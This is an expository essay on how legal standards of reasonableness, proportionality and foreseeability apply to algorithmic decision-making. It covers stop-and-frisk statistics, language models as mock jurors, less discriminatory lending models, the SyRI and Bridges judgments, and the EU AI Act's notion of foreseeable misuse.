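A weapon, usually a knife, was found in 3% of the stops. In 43% of the stops, or about 124,000, the estimated chance of finding a weapon was below 1%.

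| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops that found a weapon | 2.5% | 3.6% | 11% |
| Stops with an estimated chance below 1% | 49% | 34% | 19% |

Much of this gap came from location. Police stopped people on weaker evidence in high-crime areas, especially in public housing, and most residents of those areas were Black or Hispanic. To separate race from location, Goel and colleagues re-estimated the chance for each stop of a Black person as if that person had been white, with everything else unchanged. The average rose from 2.5% to 3.8%, so officers seem to have required less evidence to stop Black people than white people in similar situations.

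The results depend on the forms, and officers may have left some stops unrecorded or ticked whichever reasons were usually accepted. They may also have noticed things the form didn't cover. Goel and colleagues reply that police must be able to state their reasons for a stop, so a reason that nobody can write down is a poor legal defence.

The researchers also turned the model into a rule simple enough to use on the street. An officer gives three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge and one for sights or sounds of crime, and makes the stop only if the total reaches a threshold for the area. The rule would have found half the weapons with 8% of the stops. "Furtive movements" earns no points because it didn't help to predict a weapon. Yet in *Floyd v. City of New York*, the 2013 case that found the city's practices unconstitutional, an analysis of the same kind of forms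 had counted "furtive movements" in a "high crime area" as sufficient grounds for a stop.

### Individual suspicion and fixed numbers

The main legal objection is that suspicion must concern the particular person. Suppose 2% of the people who leave a building carry illegal weapons. If the law required only a 1% chance, police could stop everyone who came out, including people who had done nothing to attract attention. American courts require a "particularized" basis for a stop. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a warrant to search a bar did not allow police to search a customer just because he was there.

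One reply is that all suspicion relies on generalisations. An officer who stops a man with a bulge under his jacket is assuming something about such men. This is true, but the bulge at least relates to what he is carrying, while his age and address would count against him every time he left home. The street rule partly meets this objection because it applies only to people whom an officer already wanted to stop. That condition is also statistically necessary, because the model's training data did not include people whom officers had let walk past.

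In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Supreme Court said that probable cause can't be reduced to percentages, and Goel and colleagues note that courts haven't set a numerical threshold for reasonable suspicion either. One good reason is that a 1% chance that someone is carrying a bomb may justify a stop even if a 1% chance of a small knife doesn't. Another is that a published points system would tempt officers to call more objects suspicious.

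Without numerical estimates, a police force can defend each weak stop separately and never have to justify all 124,000 together. The estimates are better suited to assessing the stops as a group than to judging them one at a time. A court or police chief could treat the pattern as evidence of a problem without telling officers to calculate a probability during a stop. Officers can also become more selective without software. In the last four months of 2013, after several court rulings against the police, weapon stops fell by 88% compared with a year earlier, and the share that found a weapon rose from 3% to 11%.

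Police might argue that stops also deter people from carrying weapons, but Goel and colleagues respond that officers gave suspicion of a weapon as their reason, and that an effective tactic can still be illegal. The claimed benefits are also open to doubt. In *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing*, Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues compared the costs and benefits of stops in Nashville and New York. They found that the stops fell disproportionately on communities of colour without achieving their stated safety goals.

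### Language models as mock jurors

A different approach is to predict what people would call reasonable. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated Jaeger's work with simulated people to test whether language models can do this. However, a model may have memorised legal textbooks, which teach that common practice is only evidence of reasonable care and that the cost of a precaution matters a great deal. A model that copied the textbooks would give different answers from Jaeger's participants.

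Arbel gave seven models accident stories in which either 90% or 10% of people took a precaution that was either cheap or expensive. Each story went to a fresh session, so a model couldn't see what had changed and guess what the researcher wanted. In half the trials the model played a character, such as a 61-year-old married homeowner who leaned Democrat. The table shows how much each change raised the negligence score on a 21-point scale.

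| Change in the story | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Most people take the precaution | 5.0 points | 9.7 points |
| The precaution is cheap | 1.1 points (not significant) | 4.4 points |

Common practice affected the models' judgments more than cost did, as it does with people. The only exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which cost had the larger effect. But both effects were larger in the models than in people. A lawyer could use the models to learn which argument is likely to matter more to a jury, but would be unwise to rely on their scores in a close case.

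In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco instead asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions that called for numbers. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal one. These were some of the median answers for the reasonable amount.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
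| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgement fairly well, though their answers favour governments and companies. That seems generous when one answer is nine times the other. The models may sometimes have answered a question about a standard with a rule from their training data. American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order, and most models said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering, a common figure in state laws.

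The models also agreed with each other much more than people did, so a judge who got the same answer from five models could mistake this for agreement among the public. The models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants.

Predicting how judges will rule is a separate task. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to American federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern. The case wasn't about reasonableness, and newer models may behave differently. But if the judges were wrong to be swayed by sympathy, a model that predicted them perfectly would have to repeat their mistake.

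People may not have a fixed idea of a reasonable person. According to *How to make a reasonable person*, they start from the defendant, keep what was normal about the defendant, and focus on the unusual actions that led to the harm. A general survey of people or models could miss this if it left out the details of the case.

### Predicting a verdict and justifying it

Judges already have to guess what ordinary people think. In *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a judge decided that no reasonable person would have taken a television advertisement as a real offer to trade a fighter jet for Pepsi points. Arbel suggests that judges could check such guesses against models, as they might check a word in a dictionary, and then explain why they agree or disagree. In *Majoritarian Signals*, Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026) likewise treat models' answers as possible evidence of shared understandings, if courts examine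 them carefully.

This is a modest use, and it leaves the judge responsible. Letting the prediction decide the case would be much harder to defend. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 95% of benefit officials would say a jobseeker hadn't taken "reasonable steps" to find work. The jobseeker still wouldn't know what they should have done, and those officials might all have overlooked that the jobseeker couldn't get home from a night shift because the last bus leaves before it ends.

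Predictions based on common practice can also protect bad practice. In a 1932 case about the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*, whose barges sank in a storm, Hand held the tugs' owners responsible because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time. If the court had relied on a model that gave as much weight to common practice as Arbel's did, it might well have found the owners not liable.

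A language model can also write reasons, but fluent reasons written after a prediction may have nothing to do with how the software made that prediction. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes how one system could match a case to similar past cases and another could supply the reasons, leaving an overworked official to rubber-stamp the decision. It asks whether thinking is a duty that officials can't delegate.

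Courts accept jury verdicts even though juries normally give no reasons for them. But jurors hear the evidence, argue with each other and take responsibility for the result, while a prediction of their verdict is made without anyone doing these things.

### Changing the standard to fit the machine

Sheppard (2021) argues in *The Reasonableness Machine* that a vague standard can sometimes be easier to automate than a rule. If a rule doesn't suit a computer, the legislature has to change it openly. But a standard already allows several readings, so supporters of automation can choose the one that is easiest to program and present it as what the law meant all along.

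For example, reasonable driving could be defined as average driving. The software would then only need to check whether the defendant drove faster than most people do on that road in that weather, and many cars already record the data. This would be a significant change, because no American state's model jury instructions direct jurors to use average conduct. The instructions commonly state that the law doesn't specify what a careful person would do and that jurors must decide.

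Sheppard ranks five readings of the negligence test by how easily developers could get the data, how reliable the result would be and how well it fits existing law. In this table, 1 is best.

| Reading of "reasonable" | Data | Reliability | Fit with law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average conduct | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hand formula | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Social convention | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Moral judgement | 5 | 5 | 2 |
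| The test doesn't really guide jurors | 1 | 1 (uncertain) | 5 |

The readings of reasonableness that fit the law best are the hardest to program. Sheppard expected supporters of automation to favour the Hand formula at first and move towards social convention as data and technology improved. He wrote before current language models existed, and Arbel's results suggest that a rough version of that reading may already be cheap to produce.

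An agency makes the same kind of change on a small scale when it interprets "reasonable steps" as five job applications a week. Colorado's draft factors for deciding when human review is "commercially reasonable" are a less drastic change, because someone still has to weigh them.

Sheppard argues that even a perfect program would have a drawback, because it would remove the jurors. Jury service lets citizens take part in government, and an open-ended test makes jurors give each other reasons. This argument applies less to a benefits office, which never used juries, but a claimant there may also care whether the person judging their claim had to think about it.

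### Officials who rely on AI

British law has a way to examine an official's use of AI without calculating what is reasonable. It comes from *Tameside*, a 1976 House of Lords case. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, although the previous council had agreed to replace them. The education secretary thought it was too late to organise the selection of pupils, especially since teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered the council to go ahead with the previous council's plan.

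The education secretary lost. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked the right question and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). The right question was whether the council was acting unreasonably, and the minister hadn't found out whether it could run a satisfactory selection without the teachers' help.

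Huq argues that this duty to inquire should cover AI recommendations. The UK's safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influenced the result. Under *Tameside*, an official who relies on the software would have to look into whether it is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How thorough the inquiry must be would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the software.

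In the benefits agency example, the software flagged 500 claims, but only 80 were irregular. An official who doesn't know those figures might treat a flag as strong evidence of fraud, even though 84% of flagged claimants had done nothing wrong. Caseworkers can't test the model themselves, so in practice the agency would have to measure the error rate and tell its staff. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly argues that councils may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where important data came from or how good it was.

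The duty is fairly weak. The authority decides what to investigate, and a court won't intervene just because more inquiries would have been sensible. The court applies the *Wednesbury* standard, so the authority loses only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether this is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq replies that the existing test is sufficient, because the more an official relies on the software, the more irrational it is not to know whether the software works.

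Two recent cases give Huq some support, though neither settles what officials must find out about software. The Court of Appeal said in *Balajigari* (2019) that having the relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a 2025 judgment suggesting that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty to inquire in some immigration detention cases.

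The Home Office's asylum tools could provide a test. One summarises asylum interviews and another searches for policy information. Neither recommends a decision, but a caseworker who reads a faulty summary may never learn what the applicant said. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concludes that there has been no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions or whether they discriminate.

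Asylum seekers would first have to find out that a caseworker had used the tools. If they then won in court, the judge would normally send the case back for a new decision, and the Home Office could lawfully refuse them again after making better inquiries.

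## Necessity and proportionality in software and data

An official can investigate a piece of software thoroughly and still use it in a way that intrudes too far on people's lives. European courts deal with this through the proportionality test. In its usual form, it requires four things of a measure that restricts a right:

- a legitimate aim, meaning a purpose that the law allows,
- suitability, meaning that the measure helps to achieve the aim,
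- no less intrusive means of achieving it about as well,
- a fair balance between the benefit and the harm to the people affected.

"Necessity" can mean the third step alone or the whole test. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, uses the wider sense when it requires an intrusion to be "necessary in a democratic society".

The benefits agency's software flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, including 120 of the 200 irregular ones. Suppose the agency now wants to add every claimant's bank records.

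| Step | What data can show | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | How much irregular claims cost | Whether the law allows this purpose |
| Suitability | Whether the software beats random selection | How large an improvement is worth having |
| No less intrusive means | How well the alternatives perform | Which is less intrusive, and how much performance to give up |
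| Fair balance | How many people the measure helps and harms | Whether the benefit justifies the harm |

Data are most useful for assessing suitability. If the agency picked 1,000 claims at random, it would expect to find about 20 irregular ones, so finding 120 with the software is strong evidence that it works.

The third step requires a judgement, though it looks just as easy to measure. In *Bank Mellat* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered whether a less intrusive measure could have been used "without unacceptably compromising" the objective. Software can measure how much a less intrusive measure would compromise the objective, but someone has to decide how much is unacceptable.

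### Removing data

The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing. One way to test this is to remove some of the data, retrain the model and measure how much worse it performs. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega et al., 2020) bases a definition of data minimization on this idea. It expresses the purpose as a performance target, and the system should use the least data that still lets it reach that target.

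The target can apply to the average user or to each user separately. Biega and colleagues tested both versions on recommender systems, which suggest items such as films. Using less data didn't necessarily reduce average performance much, but it could affect some users much more than others.

Suppose the agency's software finds 120 irregular claims with the bank records and 116 without them. The records are necessary if the target is 120, but not if it is 115. The overall figures may also hide errors that affect one group more than others. If the software wrongly flags far more self-employed people without their bank records, some of those people may prefer to share them.

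Overlapping data make the results harder to interpret. If payslips and tax records show the same income, the agency can remove either without making its decisions worse, but removing both may make them much worse. The experiment shows that one of them is unnecessary, but not which one claimants would rather keep private. The agency also has to obtain the data before it can test whether it needs them, although it could start with a small sample of claimants who volunteer.

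Some people need to reveal less than others for software to make accurate predictions about them. In 2023, Cuong Tran and Ferdinando Fioretto designed software that chooses which details to request from each person. In some tests, people could withhold about 90% of their information without making the predictions less accurate. A lender could use a similar method to stop asking questions once further answers were unlikely to change its decision.

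However, removing data may protect privacy less than people expect. In a 2025 paper, Ganesh, Fioretto and colleagues tested several minimisation methods and found that the amount of data removed did not match the privacy gained. The remaining data can still identify someone or reveal what is missing. For example, if an agency deletes a claimant's nationality but keeps their language and place of birth, the nationality can often still be inferred.

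### Searching for a less discriminatory model

American discrimination law has a similar step. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful if it puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage, even unintentionally. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains how a case proceeds. A rejected loan applicant first shows a disparity, such as a lower approval rate for women. The lender can then argue business necessity, for example that its model predicts default reasonably well. The applicant can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative that serves the lender's goals equally well.

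Such alternatives often exist because many models can be equally accurate overall but still disagree about individuals. Even retraining the same type of model with different random numbers can change who gets a loan.

The search is an optimisation problem. If *m*₀ is the current model, *D* measures disparity and *P* measures performance, the lender looks for the model *m* that will

minimise *D*(*m*) subject to *P*(*m*) ≥ *P*(*m*₀) − ε.

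ε (epsilon) is the largest loss of performance the lender has to accept. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply, and the lender compares two models.

| | Model A (current) | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| Men approved | 70% | 69% |
| Women approved | 58% | 64% |
| Gap in approvals | 12 points | 5 points |

Model B approves 300 more women and 50 fewer men than model A, and makes 80 more mistakes. The lender can keep model A if ε is half a percentage point, but has to switch to model B if ε is one point. More data would help the lender estimate what the 80 mistakes cost, but would not determine how much it ought to pay to narrow the gap between men and women.

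Regulators haven't given a number either. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) found that American agencies had described the alternative as "equally effective" or "approximately equally effective". In cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) suggested alternatives that would have cost lenders some interest revenue. Practitioners interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) complained about the lack of concrete guidance. A few described building thousands of models and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. The lender in the example would probably choose model B under that practice.

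The lender also has to choose how to measure disparity. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) used measures such as the gap in false negatives between groups, while Laufer and colleagues used the gap in approval rates. The choice can change which group appears to be disadvantaged, as with Amsterdam's welfare model.

Gillis and colleagues limited both kinds of error and solved the problem exactly for linear models, which add up points like a traditional credit scorecard. Their method either produces a fairer model or certifies that none exists. The certificate covers only linear models and the data tested, so a different type of model might still be fairer.

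### The limits of the search

An applicant who sues can almost always find a model that looks better on existing data. Laufer and colleagues give the absurd example of a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the lender's old data, and everyone in its new data. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new, but no lender could use it. A complex model that has memorised its training data has the same fault in a less obvious form.

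Laufer and colleagues require that an alternative model be "reasonably projected" in future to be at least as accurate and to produce significantly less disparity. Their mathematical definition therefore still depends on a judgement about what is reasonable. Simpler models tend to generalise better, but a court would still have to compare the models case by case.

If two groups repay at different rates, a perfectly accurate model must approve them at different rates, so a lender might argue that it can't reduce the gap without losing accuracy. Suppose each group has 500 applicants, and 90% of the first group and 80% of the second would repay. If a model's score is the share of good applicants it approves minus the share of bad ones it approves, a perfect model scores 100% and has an approval gap of ten percentage points.

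The way to close the gap that lowers the score least is to refuse 50 of the 850 good applicants, all from the first group. This lowers the score by 5.9 points, to 94.1%. For any model that scores 94.1% or less, there is therefore a possible alternative with no gap and at least the same score. A model that approves 85% of good applicants and 40% of bad ones scores 45%, so the lender can't rely on this argument. But the calculation assumes that someone knows who would repay, so it doesn't show that a lender could find the better model using application forms.

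Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But they showed that a lender with full information could efficiently get as close to the best answer as it liked. Computational difficulty is therefore a weak reason for not finding a less discriminatory model if the law requires only that the alternative be noticeably better.

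In a simple search, they retrained a model up to 100 times, chose the version with the smallest gap on one set of data, and tested it on another. With American census data, the search reduced the gap by about one percentage point for one type of model and slightly improved its performance. For another type, it reduced the gap by 1.7 points but worsened performance. With a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, the search made no significant difference.

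The search often missed the fairest of the 100 models. With the German data, it found that model only about 1% of the time, no better than picking at random. Courts should therefore be careful about punishing a lender for testing and rejecting a model that later turns out to be fairer.

A lender also needs to know when it can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes estimating how much more the lender could gain by continuing to retrain, which would give it evidence to show a court. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types of model as well as versions of the same type, and uses mortgage lending as its example.

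When evidence is uncertain, the side without the burden of proof tends to benefit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a statistical test that starts from the assumption that no less discriminatory alternative exists. When data are scarce, as they are for applicants whom lenders refuse, the test may fail to reject that assumption even if it is false.

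### Disparate impact in American law today

The federal government has largely abandoned this approach. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removes the "effects test" from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule also states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and set the rule to take effect on 21 July (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

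Mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act, and some states, such as New Jersey, have their own disparate-impact rules. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) therefore predicts the biggest effects in areas like credit cards, car finance and personal loans. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the second lawsuit over the rule on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

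In employment, the government can't remove the disparate-impact doctrine by changing a regulation, because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Instead, the Justice Department issued an opinion on 9 June 2026 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act, had interpreted the Act unconstitutionally. Under the opinion, a hiring practice meets the business-necessity test if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" (quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*). The applicant must identify an equally effective alternative, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that effectiveness includes cost and ease of administration.

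This amounts to setting ε to zero. An employer could reject a tool like model B for its extra mistakes, no matter how much it narrowed the gap.

The department is mainly concerned that liability for unequal results pressures employers to make decisions based on race. An employer that chooses between models by comparing racial outcomes does consider race, even if the chosen model doesn't use it. But if two models perform equally well, the employer has no business reason to prefer the one with the larger racial gap in outcomes.

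Former EEOC leaders called the opinion legally flawed and described disparate impact as one of the few legal reasons for employers to check automated hiring tools for unjustified barriers. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) stresses that the opinion doesn't bind courts and that workers can still sue. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines on employee selection. Ogletree Deakins points out that if the guidelines are withdrawn, employers would lose the protection they give to properly validated tests but would still be liable under the Act.

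### Putting numbers on the balance

Even if no gentler method would work, the benefit may not justify the harm. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a "weight formula" for this last step. In slightly simplified notation, it is

*W* = (*I*₁ × *A*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *A*₂ × *R*₂).

The top line describes the right that a measure restricts, and the bottom line describes the aim the measure serves. *I* is how seriously the measure affects the right, or how much the aim would suffer without the measure. *A* is the general importance of the right or aim, and *R* is how reliable the claims about that right or aim are. Alexy scores *I* and *A* as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious, and *R* as 1, ½ or ¼. The right prevails if *W* is above 1, and the measure prevails if it is below 1. If *W* is exactly 1, the legislature can choose.

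One of Alexy's examples is the health warning on cigarette packets, which interferes only lightly with the tobacco company's freedom and prevents serious harm. If everything else is equal, *W* is ¼ and the warning is justified.

The benefits agency's plan to collect bank records is a less clear case. Suppose privacy and fraud prevention are equally important in general, so *A* cancels out. A privacy campaigner and the agency might fill in the other values as follows.

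| | Campaigner | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the intrusion | 4 | 2 |
| Reliability of that claim | 1 | 1 |
| Harm to fraud prevention without the records | 2 | 4 |
| Reliability of that claim | ½ | 1 |
| *W* | 4 | ½ |

A trial could settle part of this disagreement. If it showed that the bank records help detect fraud, the campaigner would have to raise ½ to 1, and *W* would fall from 4 to 2. The campaigner would still conclude that the plan is disproportionate, because the trial can't show whether reading someone's bank records is a moderate intrusion or a serious one.

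Critics usually object that these numbers only record a judgement someone has already made. Stavros Tsakyrakis argued in 2009 that balancing gives a false impression of precision and avoids the moral reasoning that rights require. The choice of scale can also affect the result. If one side scores 4 and 1 and the other scores 2 and 2, they tie because each pair multiplies to 4. On a scale of 1, 2 and 3, the first side's 4 would become a 3, and it would lose by 3 to 4.

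Alexy accepts that people have to argue for the values they put into the formula. It is meant to show which judgements the conclusion depends on. For example, the campaigner and the agency can see that they disagree about the intrusion itself as well as the evidence. That is useful in an argument, but the formula gives software no way to produce the values.

If an agency builds such values into software, it should at least keep them visible. Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection*, point out that balancing rights often leads to "yes, but" answers instead of a plain yes or no. They propose keeping thresholds and similar settings separate from the program code so that people can inspect and change them. A lender could do the same with ε, which would let a regulator see how much performance the lender was willing to give up.

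### The SyRI judgment

In the SyRI case, the Hague District Court (2020) had to judge proportionality under Article 8 without seeing how the software worked. The system linked records from public bodies, gave people points for risk indicators and produced risk reports on some of those who scored above a cut-off.

The government easily passed the early steps of the test. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing social need, citing uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had achieved nothing, but the court held that the state didn't have to show beforehand that the system was effective. This seems lenient, because effectiveness is the part of the test that can best be checked with data. The court knew of five completed projects, whose results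 the state could have compared with random checks.

The court ruled against the government on fair balance. The legislation allowed 17 broad categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data they didn't cover. Each participating body checked only whether its own data were necessary. Before a project began, no independent party had to consider the combined effect of linking all the files. An advisory group reviewed projects, but its advice wasn't binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in fighting fraud.

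The legislation also didn't require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them, although a report could stay on the register for two years. The state had used the system only in what it called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the software would treat low income or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud.

The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It described the software as a simple decision tree with validated indicators, but the court could not check this or tell whether the safeguards against bias worked. Employees looked for false positives before issuing a report, but the court gave this little weight because their method for making the final selection was also secret.

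The court didn't find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. Secrecy counted against the state because the state had to justify the intrusion but withheld the evidence that might have done so. In Alexy's terms, nobody outside the government could judge how reliable its claims were.

The state's worry about fraudsters has some merit, and the court didn't insist on full publication. It allowed that other legal safeguards might make up for the secrecy. One might be an independent body that could inspect the model in confidence and stop a project. The court also accepted that risk profiles aren't always disproportionate, and distinguished earlier Dutch cases in which agencies had compared a limited set of data using objective criteria.

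The missing safeguards were enough to make the legislation unlawful, so the court didn't decide whether it was clear enough for people to foresee how it might affect them.

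## Foreseeability in software and data

Lawyers use "foreseeable" in two senses. A law is foreseeable if people can tell in advance how it may affect them. In the SyRI case, the Hague court left open whether the legislation met this test. A harm is foreseeable if a careful person would have realised that it might happen.

### Whom to look for and where

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition near him in a shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. Any interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law". In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal explained that this requires published rules with consequences people can foresee, and that the scope of a power must not be "dependent on the will of those who apply it".

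The police failed this test on two questions. The first was whom they could put on a watchlist. Their documents listed people wanted on suspicion of an offence, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested the police. The second was where they could put the cameras. The documents mentioned past use at concerts, sporting events and indoor arenas, but set no limits on location. The police didn't need a reason to think that someone on the watchlist would be where they used the cameras.

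Bridges lost on proportionality because the court considered the effect on him negligible and said that scanning many other people too didn't give that effect more weight. So a use of software can be proportionate and still be unlawful because no rules control it.

A law can be foreseeable even if people can't predict each use of the power it grants. In *Malone* (1984), a case about phone tapping, the European Court of Human Rights held that the law must give people an adequate idea of the circumstances and conditions in which the police may listen to calls, but need not warn them when the police are likely to do so.

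### Broad powers and arbitrary ones

The Metropolitan Police's revised policy passed the same test in 2026. Martin Utley, an expert for the claimants, calculated that the policy's definition of a crime hotspot could allow cameras in 85% of the force's area, or 62% on a later estimate. Holgate and Farbey refused to admit this evidence. They reasoned that a power can be broad without being arbitrary if clear criteria determine when officers may use it. They contrasted the policy with the terrorism powers in *Gillan* (2010), which had let officers search people on a hunch.

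This makes sense as a limit on the police, but it does little to help Londoners predict whether a camera will scan them. The police can put some people, such as those wanted by the courts, on a watchlist without any connection between them and the place where the cameras are. For these people, the judges relied partly on a compulsory proportionality assessment, which is itself a judgement by officers.

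The judges also declined to consider what permanent cameras might lead to, because that would be speculation. Two months later, the Met announced plans for dozens of fixed cameras in central London by the end of the year (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*).

### Discretion makes decisions harder to predict

If a benefits agency requires five job applications a week, every claimant knows what to do. An official with discretion could waive the rule in a town with one employer, but the next claimant can't be sure that a different official would do the same.

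A fixed rule can be perfectly foreseeable and still unjust. Lord Sumption similarly said in *Gallagher* (2019) that a rule that applies in every case may be disproportionate, but it doesn't leave people subject to an official's will. A Dutch parent who knew how the tax authority read the childcare law could have predicted the €10,000 demand exactly.

Courts try to leave officials some discretion while controlling how they use it. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of the Met case describes specialist operational judgement as a guard against both arbitrariness and rigidity. In *Roberts* (2015), the UK Supreme Court accepted a power to search people for weapons without individual suspicion. A senior officer needed evidence to authorise its use, the authorisation covered a limited area and time, and officers had to record each search.

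A benefits agency could also let officials use discretion only in the claimant's favor. Five applications would always be enough, but an official could accept fewer for a good reason. Claimants would then know the most applications they could need. The agency would still have to check that officials weren't more lenient with some groups than with others, as the Kentucky bail judges were.

### Models that change

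Neither facial recognition judgment deals with a model that its developers retrain. The nearest comparison is the Met's similarity cut-off, which changed twice in July 2024, each time affecting whom the software flagged. The lower court in *Bridges* thought it impractical to specify such settings in legislation, and the Court of Appeal's objections concerned other matters.

Retraining a model can change its results far more than changing a cut-off does. Suppose an agency investigates claims that score above 70. A claimant scores 68 in March and 73 in April, although nothing in her file has changed, because the agency retrained the model in between. She could not have foreseen the investigation even if she had known the cut-off.

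The agency could test for this by running both versions on the same 10,000 claims. If the new version flags 300 claims that the old one didn't and drops 250 that it did, the total rises by only 50, but 550 people get different treatment. The agency could publish the number of changed results to show the public how stable the system is, and a caseworker could review the 300 newly flagged claims before anyone investigates them.

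Language models add another difficulty because they can give different answers to the same question. Suppose an agency asks one whether a claimant had a "good and sufficient reason" for leaving a job, and it answers yes in 80% of runs. Two claimants with identical files would get different answers 32% of the time. Taking the majority answer from five independent runs would reduce this to about 11%. Developers can also use settings that make the answers more consistent, but a slightly different description of the same facts might still change the result, and a consistent answer may still be wrong.

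Officials also disagree with each other, but a claimant can ask an official for reasons and dispute them. There is no reason for a difference that comes from random sampling. Lord Sumption's test is a poor fit here because software has no will of its own. Still, a court could reasonably call a result arbitrary if it depends on chance or the date of the last update rather than on the law.

The human rights test applies to public authorities, so a private lender could change its model every week without breaching it.

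### Foreseeable misuse

Foreseeability matters most in negligence law, where people are generally liable only for risks that they foresaw or that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The EU's AI Act uses a related idea, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as using a system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Developers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both normal use and such misuse, and design human oversight with both in mind.

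Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and tells customers to read every application, but they read only the top 30 and reject the rest. The company could hardly claim this was unforeseeable, given the evidence on how people use rankings. That claim would be more plausible if an employer used the software to choose whom to make redundant, at least until the company learned that customers were doing so.

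The definition of foreseeable misuse is partly circular because it relies on foreseeable behaviour. It also gives no probability above which a company should have expected a misuse. Complaints and incident reports help show what was foreseeable, since a misuse that has already happened ten times is hard to call unforeseeable.

### A library of scenarios

In *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) propose calculating foreseeability, using self-driving cars as their example. They object to treating an event as foreseeable only if it falls within limits drawn from simulations. Under that test, if no simulation included a child running after a ball, hitting the child would count as unforeseeable, though any driver should expect a child to do this.

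They would instead build a library of scenarios, such as changing lanes on a motorway. One expert, the builder, chooses the relevant factors, such as speed and weather. Another, the validator, checks that the scenarios are realistic and complete. The library should include two cars merging at once, but not a plane landing on the road. The car's software then chooses an action in each scenario, and the experts revise the scenarios and the car's behaviour until the validator accepts the result as reasonable.

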